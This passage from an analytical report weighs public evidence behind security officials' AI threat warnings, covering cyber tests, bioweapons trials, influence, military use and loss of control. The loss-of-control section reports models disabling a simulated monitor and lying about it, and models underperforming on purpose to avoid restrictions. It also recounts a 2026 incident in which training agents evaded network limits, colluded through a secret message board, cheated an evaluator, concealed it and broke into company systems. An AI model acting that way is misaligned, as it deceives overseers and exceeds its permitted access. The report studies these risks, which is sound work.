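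Her largest request was for a global agreement, which Britain plans to pursue when it chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere", she said. If she is right, no country can protect itself by regulating only its own companies.

News reports focused mainly on AI, but Metreweli also spoke about Russia. Inquisitr reports that she blamed Moscow for a fake transcript of a call between the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. She also said conflict with Russia was not inevitable, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI threats*. Like McCallum, she stressed AI without saying whether it was a greater danger than Russia.

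### How much weight to give the speeches

Intelligence agencies compete for public money, and a frightening speech may help them get it. That is a reason to be cautious about everything their leaders say, but it doesn't explain why they now talk so much more about AI. McCallum could have argued for a larger budget by citing only Russia and Iran. A new threat may be a stronger argument for new money, though, because ministers have not already paid for a response to it.

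The audience and the occasion matter too. In December 2025, Metreweli spoke at MI6's London headquarters about how the service keeps Britain safe (Metreweli, 2025, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*). In Doha she was addressing people from many countries, and a danger they all share is a better basis for agreement than a list of British grievances. *MI6 Chief Warns AI Poses 'Potentially Catastrophic Risks'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that she urged the West and China to agree on guardrails, which would have been awkward if she had also named China as a leading threat.

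Diplomacy can also make a threat sound smaller. In his 2025 speech, McCallum used more than a third of the passage on China to explain why Britain should be pragmatic and maintain a substantive relationship with the country. He made no similar case for engaging with Russia or Iran. A listener who compared only the tone of the three passages might underestimate how much Chinese spying MI5 deals with.

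Metreweli's speech was also in line with government policy. ABC News reports that Burnham warned the same week that AI was in danger of developing beyond human control. He may have been relying on his intelligence agencies, or they may have been supporting his plans for the G20. In either case, his speech and hers shouldn't count as two independent judgements.

Some critics distrust such speeches. The Morning Star, a left-wing newspaper, complained in *Spook season with McCallum* (2024) that people treat intelligence chiefs as neutral but would consider the same words partisan if a politician said them. It also objected that the evidence is always too secret to share, and that the security services have publicised false evidence before. Adler (2026) wrote in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* that McCallum's 2026 speech "read like the script of a spy movie".

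The Morning Star's point about false evidence is more serious. In 2002 the British government published a dossier of intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and much of it was wrong. Several Western agencies had believed that Iraq had such weapons, partly because they shared some unreliable sources. The AI Security Institute and the companies it works with could now similarly influence several agencies at once, so agreement between MI5, MI6 and the NCSC is only moderately reassuring.

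A warning is harder to dismiss when rivals agree on it. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, also warned in September 2026 that AI was making cyber attacks easier, and he had no reason to help British agencies get more money. He may have had similar interests of his own, but he and the NCSC probably did not rely on the same secret reports.

Some of the claims deserve more trust than others because the agencies have secret evidence that few outsiders can see. MI5 investigates terrorists and can see what they typed into a chatbot if it seizes their computers. McCallum says his officers have caught people trying to plan attacks with AI. That is probably true, though he doesn't reveal how many there were or whether AI helped them much.

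MI5 has less of an advantage in predicting whether AI will outthink people. The companies that build the models know more about them than MI5 does, and independent researchers publish much of the relevant evidence. Metreweli said that MI6 was "with the labs", which may let it learn of developments early. Even so, her statement that recursive self-improvement is imminent deserves about as much weight as a well-informed AI researcher's forecast.

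## Evidence from AI-assisted cyber attacks

Officials who argue that AI should rank higher cite cyber attacks more than any other danger. Outsiders can check more of the evidence on cyber attacks than on most other AI risks, because software makers publish the flaws they fix, government scientists test what models can do, and some victims report attacks. There is strong evidence of what the models can do, but much weaker evidence of how much damage people have done with them.

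### How AI could make attacks worse

Most software contains mistakes, and some of them, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider steal data or take over a computer. When a software maker learns of one, it writes a correction, or patch, which every organisation using the software has to install. Until an organisation does so, anyone who knows about the flaw and can work out how to use it may be able to break into its systems.

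AI can speed up the search for such flaws. It can also do technical work that once required years of training, so more people can attempt an attack. The Five Eyes agencies warned in June 2026 that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors and increases the speed and complexity of attacks", according to Dawn's *Five Eyes spy alliance warns AI can outpace cybersecurity norms* (2026).

Faster attacks leave less time for repairs. If attackers need 30 days to work out how to use a newly published flaw and a hospital needs 40 days to install the patch, the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days and the hospital still needs 40, it is exposed for 38 days. Slow repairs are common, and in a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published in November, US senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds warned that testing and installing patches across connected systems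 can take weeks or months.

Britain's NCSC judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but unlikely to change what they want. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated "for far too long". By this account, the size of the danger depends on neglected software as well as on AI. That may be why the Five Eyes agencies gave organisations largely the same advice as they had for decades, as CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* pointed out.

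### The extortion campaign of 2025

A single cybercriminal used Anthropic's AI tool to run the data-extortion campaign that Gabbard cited to senators, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The Japan Times (2025) also attributed the campaign to one hacker. Anthropic did not link it to any state. Defense One mistakenly called it a Chinese operation and may have confused it with a separate case in Anthropic's report that did involve a Chinese attacker.

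A criminal used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and a defence contractor. The criminal stole their data and threatened to publish it. According to Anthropic, the agent helped break into networks, sorted the stolen files, worked out how much each victim could pay and drafted the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic also writes that some were higher.

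Anthropic concluded that one person with AI could now have the impact of a whole criminal team. The case is stronger evidence for that than for the claim that AI makes novices dangerous, because this criminal gave the agent detailed instructions and a list of preferred methods. Another case in the report is better evidence that AI can make up for a lack of skill. North Koreans who had obtained programming jobs under false pretences appeared unable to do basic technical work without Claude.

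Anthropic does not report how many victims paid, but if all 17 had paid $500,000, the criminal would have collected $8.5 million. In the same testimony by Gabbard, ODNI estimated that North Korean hackers probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and did not connect those thefts with AI. Ransoms are only part of the harm, since victims also have to repair their systems and nobody can make a leaked medical record private again. Even so, the one real case Gabbard cited was small by the standards of a national threat review.

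Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which investigated the misuse of its own product. The company had little reason to invent an embarrassing story, though the story also makes its product look capable. A larger problem is that Anthropic can observe only its own customers, not criminals who run a downloaded model on their own computers, so its cases cannot show how common such attacks are.

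### Tests of what models can do

The best public evidence of AI models' cyber skills comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested them since 2023. In one type of test, a model must break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

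A real attack takes many such steps in a row, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

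The range was easier than many real targets because AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network at the start, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second range, which simulated industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the office systems before reaching that equipment. A newer version of Mythos later completed all the simulations AISI had at the time, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

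AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) highlighted how quickly the new test was solved.

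This is much stronger evidence than the April result, because the models had to find weaknesses that the testers had not planted. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which an ordinary customer would first have to get around. Zero Energy is also a simulation, and real networks may be harder to attack, though some are easier. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems in security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

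AISI also estimates how fast these skills are improving. It measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks a model could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, close to the figure Narayan later gave Parliament. AISI then found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of even the faster trend, but warned that the trend was not a forecast.

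The estimates may be too low, because AISI limited how much text the models could process on each task. In separate tests with Irregular, a security company, AISI found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more text than testers usually allow. Some models solved problems that no model had solved before. A well-funded criminal gang or foreign state could exceed the testers' limits.

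Restricting the best models gives defenders only a limited head start. According to AISI, open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months in 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight Chinese model had matched a leading Anthropic model from June on three new cyber ranges, though neither finished the hardest one. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer cannot recall it.

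### Senator Warner's claim about classified systems

AISI publishes its methods and results, so outsiders can examine its tests, but they cannot do the same for a claim that Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made at a hearing on 11 June 2026. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

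The hearing, which was not about intelligence, had four witnesses, from a technology trade association and three research organisations, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026). Rudd was not among them, so no senator could ask him what he had told Warner. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of advanced models before release, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. The only account on the public record is therefore second-hand and comes from a politician who was arguing for a policy.

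An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a more modest account. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, the official confirmed that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested the model on highly secure government systems. The official said Mythos had found some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

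The difference matters because other protections may stop an attacker from reaching a flaw. Warner had made a similar claim earlier, while Anthropic was still holding the model back. Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a 'hair on fire'* quotes him describing the model's ability to "literally break into almost any of our most secure systems". In June he described a break-in that had already happened. He may have heard about a new test, or been describing the same ability more loosely.

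Several specialists doubted that Warner's account was literally true. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, wrote that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and that he should have added caveats. In IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), Jake Williams pointed out that an attacker must get onto a classified network before exploiting anything there. Adrian Sanabria said Mythos seemed to need an expert's direction to find significant problems.

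Williams's objection still holds. Sanabria's objection was reasonable in June but does not apply to the newest models, because two of them solved Zero Energy without human help.

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the Trump administration that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", SecurityWeek reports. They wanted the government to lift an order that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models, so they had a reason to play down what was special about them. If they are right that many models can do what Mythos does, the danger to government networks is harder to contain.

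The official's confirmation makes it likely that Mythos quickly found real flaws in classified systems, but it does not support the words "almost all" or "broke into". To judge those words, an outsider would need to know how many systems the agencies tested, what access the testers started with and how much they helped the model. The agencies have good reason to keep secret any details that would help an enemy, but without them the public cannot tell a serious warning from an exaggerated one. Some social media users went further than Warner and claimed that the NSA had confirmed a breach, which Straight Arrow found to be false.

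### Flaws found and attacks observed

A more public example of AI finding serious vulnerabilities involves PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Cantwell and Rounds wrote in their letter that in October 2026 AI had uncovered decades-old flaws in PHP, and that governments and companies had shut down websites to repair them.

The case is good evidence that AI can find old flaws in important software. The senators cited a report that the problem could leave up to 70 per cent of websites exposed. However, they mentioned no attack in their letter that had used the flaws, and the only disruption they described came from site owners' own precautions.

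Across software in general, discoveries of flaws increased much more than attacks did. Martin said that by mid-September, vulnerability reports had reached record levels since the Five Eyes warning in June, but attacks had not risen in proportion. In early November, Horne said that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had received more than a thousand security fixes in one month. According to Martin, experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

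The gap has several possible explanations. Defenders may be finding the flaws first, and many flaws may be of little use to criminals. Attackers may also not need new flaws while so many organisations leave old ones unfixed. Some attacks may also have succeeded without anyone noticing yet, since spies in particular try to stay hidden.

Later in November, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, and attackers had reportedly used one of the AI tools to compromise the European Commission. The agency attributed the rise largely to cheap, capable open models and to software that security testers had built to check defences.

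None of the weaknesses involved were new, according to the NCSC. This suggests the record number of newly discovered flaws and the rise in AI-assisted attacks are mostly separate developments. So far, attackers seem to have gained more from AI's speed and low cost than from its ability to find unknown flaws.

A rise in AI-assisted attacks need not mean an equal rise in attacks overall, because some criminals may be using AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway. The announcement calls the rise "marked" but does not quantify it or establish how much extra damage victims suffered. Still, the announcement means that the September finding of no proportionate rise is now incomplete.

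Anthropic's report on misuse in September 2026 describes a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude for what the company called an "autonomous vulnerability research program", according to Martin. The group found several zero-days, or flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, in a major security product. Anthropic identified two members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. It also reported misuse by attackers linked to Russia.

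Some undergraduates are excellent hackers, so the students' age does not prove that AI replaced expertise. Finding a zero-day is also different from attacking someone with it, so the case adds more to the evidence of capability than to the evidence of harm.

Cantwell and Rounds also cited a series of cyber attacks on Japanese companies, but they did not explain AI's role in them. They wrote that some American banks could not tell whether an AI agent opening a customer's account was working for the customer or for a thief. That is a real problem for the banks, though it doesn't show how much money anyone has lost.

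### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed more than 400 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of Mythos, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. Anthropic reported that about 50 companies had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in roughly two months. One of them, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs and considered 400 of them serious. These figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and they count flaws found rather than attacks prevented, although attackers can no longer exploit a flaw against customers who have installed the patch for it.

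The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) is the most careful attempt to weigh whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The Academies, an American non-profit that advises the government on science, asked experts for a rapid assessment, and they judged that AI would probably favour attackers in the near term and might favour defenders later. The Academies did not present this as a formal finding, so it carries less weight than one of their full studies would.

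Their reasoning starts from an old imbalance, in which an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to protect everything. AI can search for flaws and write deceptive messages quickly and with little coordination. It does less to speed up the work of defenders, who have to check whether an alarm is real, agree on a response with other teams and install patches without breaking anything. In the hospital example, a model might write a patch in minutes, but the staff would still have to make sure it didn't switch off the heart monitors.

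Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, made a similar argument in September. He warned, according to Martin, that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), an academic review that combined test results, published research and a survey of experts, also concluded that attackers would probably benefit more at first.

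In the longer term, defenders have the advantage of seeing the whole of their own systems, which attackers can't easily do. The National Academies describe a future in which AI continuously searches an organisation's software, repairs it and watches for intruders. In *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), Paul England, one of the experts, called the long-term outlook "cautiously optimistic" and said the main task was to shorten the dangerous period before it. The experts did not predict when defenders would overtake attackers, and they said the improvement depended on sustained investment.

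The gains from automated defence will also be uneven. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that the largest organisations will benefit most. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, worry more about what they call trailing-edge organisations, which depend on old software, have too few security staff and install patches slowly. A small company could once reasonably assume that it was not worth a skilled attacker's time. An AI agent that can try thousands of targets cheaply makes that assumption much less safe.

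Uneven gains matter for national security because hospitals, councils and water companies may be among the slow organisations. A country's banks and technology companies could become safer while its essential services became easier to attack, and an average for the whole economy would not show the difference.

Horne has said there is a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in Britain within months. The tests make it credible that attackers will have much better tools, and the increase in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November may be the start of that rise. But the models improved enormously between spring and early November 2026 without a matching increase in attacks, so test scores alone are a poor guide to damage. The National Academies found no widely accepted way to measure AI's cyber abilities or track how they change. Officials ranking the threat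 would learn more from how long essential services take to install urgent patches and how much attacks on those services cost.

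## Evidence on weapons, terrorism, influence and loss of control

Besides cyber attacks, officials cite biological and chemical weapons, terrorism, influence campaigns, military use and loss of control as reasons to worry about AI. Some of these dangers are much easier to study than others. For example, researchers can test whether arguing with a chatbot changes volunteers' minds, but they can't ask volunteers to build a weapon.

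The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of the research. More than 100 experts contributed, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, among them Britain and China. It uses evidence published before December 2025, so parts of it are out of date.

### Biological and chemical weapons

McCallum's greatest concern about the misuse of AI is that terrorists will use it to develop biological weapons, and Metreweli's warning also covered chemical ones. AI companies share this concern. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they had no definitive evidence of the danger.

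AI models have extensive knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. In one study, an OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 models had surpassed people with doctorates on some tests of knowledge that could be misused, and that users could consistently bypass the models' safeguards.

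Novices can use some of that knowledge, at least for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people biology questions and coding problems, and let some of them use language models. Access to a model raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, though people with access still got about five out of six answers wrong.

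*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public test of whether AI helps novices with practical biology. The randomised trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone worked alone over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

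Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, but even that could be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

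So few people finished that the trial couldn't measure AI's effect precisely. On the core tasks, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to raising it more than two and a half times. Combining the data from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably gave novices a modest benefit at most.

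Newer models may help more, depending on what held the participants back. They may have lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain only by practice, or the models may have given them bad advice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had often been wrong and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

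Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak protection in any case, because the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills. They also work with SecureBio, and Mak co-wrote both articles, so the two are not independent. Repeating the 2025 trial with current models would be more convincing than either article.

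Test results are still far from an estimate of real danger, the subject of Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). An attacker who could do the laboratory work would also need equipment and controlled materials. Researchers can't test the whole process, because laws and treaties restrict them to harmless substitutes. Britain's AI Security Institute found that AI models had improved at answering biology questions but struggled to complete a full design task, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

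Most of these studies concern novices, but AI may be more useful to people who already have the skills. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), Anthropic reported in September that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This wording leaves open what the scientists intended. But if AI mainly makes experts faster, trials with undergraduates will underestimate the danger.

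Evidence is also limited on specialised open-source biology tools, which Adams says have helped adversaries' research. These tools are often easy to obtain, and a survey that Bengio and colleagues cite found safeguards on only 3 per cent of 375 of them. The survey supports Adams's point about access, but it doesn't show that any adversary has used the tools to develop a weapon. There is even less public evidence for Metreweli's warning about chemical weapons, because researchers have studied them less than biological ones.

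### Terrorism

MI5 has not published the cases behind McCallum's warnings about terrorists' use of AI, so outsiders can't judge how much AI helped.

A case in Las Vegas shows how hard it is to judge AI's role in terrorism. On New Year's Day 2025, a soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel and killed himself. Police said he had used ChatGPT to look up information about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him only publicly available information, along with warnings. The FBI said at the time that the explosion appeared to be a suicide, so the case is better evidence that people use AI to plan violence than that terrorists do.

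An attacker who used AI might have found the same facts with a search engine. To show that AI made a difference, investigators would have to know what the attacker would have done without it, and they can't run a trial to find out. Statistics are little help either, because MI5 and the police stopped only about three late-stage plots a year between 2020 and 2025. If AI caused one extra plot a year, nobody could distinguish that from ordinary variation.

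American military intelligence puts less emphasis on terrorists' use of AI. Adams expects the main jihadist threats to the United States in 2026 to come from Islamic State's branches in Syria and in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and from al-Qaeda's affiliate in Yemen. He told Congress that these groups use a broad online network of supporters to advance their plots, but did not mention AI in that part of his statement.

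AI could help a terrorist network produce and translate propaganda cheaply. But propaganda wins recruits only if people see and believe it, and a count of videos does not measure either. Governments face the same problem when they try to judge foreign influence campaigns.

### Influence campaigns

Chen and McCallum have warned about AI in influence campaigns, as ODNI did until 2025, but none of them said how many people's minds those campaigns had changed.

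In experiments on persuasion, researchers usually ask people how far they agree with a statement before and after they read something or talk to a chatbot. The table shows four experiments from the review by Bengio and colleagues, with more than 110,000 participants in all.

| Subject | Participants | Shift after AI content | Shift after human content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions, in conversation | 1,242 | 17 points | 9 points |
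| Policy issues, in written text | 25,982 | 9 points | 8 points |
| Political propaganda, in written text | 8,221 | 21 points | 23 points |
| Policy issues, mostly in conversation | 76,977 | 12 points | Not measured |

The human propaganda in the third experiment came from real covert campaigns, and AI propaganda was nearly as persuasive. So on political subjects, a government that already employs skilled propagandists would gain little persuasive power by switching to AI. It would mainly save money, and could produce far more material.

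In an experiment, people read what the researchers give them, but a real influence campaign has to attract an audience, and that audience also hears from the other side. When AI companies investigated influence operations that had used their models, they found little evidence that people had shared the material widely. About 1 per cent of the content that social media sites flagged as misleading was classed as AI-generated. That figure may be too low, because AI-written text is hard to recognise, but the true share would have to be many times higher for AI to be the main source of misleading posts.

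Bengio and colleagues concluded that people were using AI for manipulation, but not yet widely. Because of their cut-off date, this is weaker evidence about late 2026. Still, better models alone may not change this quickly. One study found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training made a model about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive, so even a hundredfold increase would add less than 4 points.

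How people use AI could bring a larger change. Recent research suggests that AI is more persuasive when people talk to it for longer and in more personal ways, and tens of millions now use companion apps. A government that could secretly influence a popular chatbot's answers could reach its existing users. Such a campaign would be hard to detect by counting fake posts, because the conversations are private.

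### Military use

Officials agree more about military AI than about any other danger in this group. ODNI, Adams and Chen all report that AI has already played a part in recent wars. The American and Chinese governments are rivals and have access to different information, so their agreement is good evidence that armies use AI, but much weaker evidence of how much difference it makes in battle.

Adams expects drones and other unmanned systems to become a growing threat to the United States itself. They are cheap and easy to adapt, and officials may struggle to tell what their users intend. He says combining them with AI will make the problem worse, but drones are already dangerous without it. Mexican cartels use armed drones against rivals and the security forces, and Adams does not suggest that these drones need AI.

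The best-known account of AI in targeting concerns Gaza. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, cited six Israeli intelligence officers who said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds checking a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for comparing intelligence.

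If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. A human analyst might make errors just as often, but could not produce such a long list so quickly. Officials fear that an enemy will gain this advantage in speed, but speed also leaves less time to catch mistakes. This is why ODNI can warn within a few paragraphs that China might take the lead in AI and that people must stay in control of the machines.

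*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing from the Federation of American Scientists, warns that armies using AI could escalate a crisis in new ways, because people have less effective control when they are short of time and information. It recommends independent evaluation of AI in such settings and notes that human approval means little if the person has no real chance to use their judgement.

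Almost nobody outside the armed forces can check how well AI targeting systems work, because armies rarely publish how often their strikes hit the wrong target. To judge whether AI makes targeting more accurate or only faster, researchers would need records of comparable strikes with and without it.

### Loss of control

The gap between what has happened and what officials such as McCallum and Metreweli fear is widest for loss of control. In their review, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control to include only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

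Experts disagree about whether loss of control, by that definition, could ever happen. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. A system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to do so, and enough access to cause harm. An expert who thinks any one of these is very unlikely can reasonably dismiss the scenario.

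Laboratory tests had found early signs of the first two by the end of 2025. In one test, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about what it had done. In others, models did worse on tests of their abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Models also increasingly recognised when they were being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

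Sceptics could reply that researchers had designed some of these situations to provoke bad behaviour. The review concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. For example, they lost track of long tasks and could not reliably copy themselves to new computers.

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 made the danger of losing control of AI less hypothetical. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, describes it in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cyber security tasks got round network restrictions and communicated with agents that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that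 hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps.

Thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cyber security test.

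Outsiders know an unusual amount about the incident because both companies published accounts and three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had described similar escapes and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

The UN panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), offers two explanations. The simpler one is that people neglected basic security and that safeguards had not kept up with the models. The more worrying one is that the way companies now train agents can give them unintended aims, so that they deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. If the first explanation is complete, better security should prevent a repeat, but researchers told Axios that security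 controls alone would not be enough as agents improved.

The strongest reason for doubt is that people stopped the agents. The incident would not count as loss of control under the definition in Bengio's review, because OpenAI could regain control. The UN panel's definition is broader and covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, found no agreed definition in the literature and proposed three degrees of severity:

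- **Deviation** causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, and the damage is too small to count as a national-level event under an American government threshold.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The OpenAI incident probably belongs in the first group. It is strong evidence that agents can break rules and work together to do so, but it is little evidence of how likely the other two outcomes are. The UN panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as evidence of safety. In an earlier report in July, it wrote that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", according to Rudaw.

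The panel and the International AI Safety Report are not fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the panel and chairs the report. He said that three conditions researchers had long warned about had now occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. His own review lists nearly the same three conditions, so the investigation of the incident is stronger evidence than the agreement between the two bodies.

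### How the evidence compares with official emphasis

The table ranks these dangers by the strength of the public evidence, not by potential harm. It lists mild and severe loss of control separately because the evidence for them is so different. Cyber attacks would rank first if they were included.

| Danger | Best public evidence | Emphasis in official statements |
|---|---|---|
| Agents breaking out of their restrictions | A real incident that outsiders investigated | Prominent in China's AI framework; two sentences on human control from ODNI |
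| Military use | Matching claims from rival governments, and press reports | High for ODNI and Adams; last of Chen's six risks |
| Influence campaigns | Large experiments, but little sign of wide reach | First for Chen; missing from ODNI's 2026 assessment |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Knowledge tests and one sizeable laboratory trial, but no known attack | McCallum's greatest concern about misuse; ODNI makes no link with AI |
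| Terrorist planning and propaganda | A few cases, with no public count | Regular in McCallum's speeches; absent from Adams's account of terrorism |
| Severe loss of control | Laboratory behaviour and expert argument | Increasingly prominent in British speeches |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. For example, the studies on biological weapons are better than those on military AI, but so far they point to only a modest effect from AI, while nobody seriously doubts that armies use AI.

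British intelligence chiefs put the most emphasis on two of the dangers with the least evidence of actual harm. This can be reasonable, because a threat's rank should depend on its impact as well as its likelihood. A successful biological attack could kill far more people than any influence campaign, so a small chance of one deserves attention. But McCallum's choice of subject doesn't show that the evidence for it is especially strong.

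The measured reach of AI-made disinformation campaigns is small, so ODNI's omission of the subject looks more defensible than its critics allow. But ODNI did not give that reason, and the evidence had not changed enough in a year to explain why it dropped the subject entirely. The same evidence weakens Chen's case for ranking political rumours first, unless he considers even a small amount of dissent a serious danger.

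FAS suggests that policymakers ask what evidence would change their minds, and whether it will arrive while they can still act. Evidence about influence campaigns probably will, because researchers can measure a campaign's reach while it is still small, but the first conclusive evidence about biological weapons could be an outbreak.

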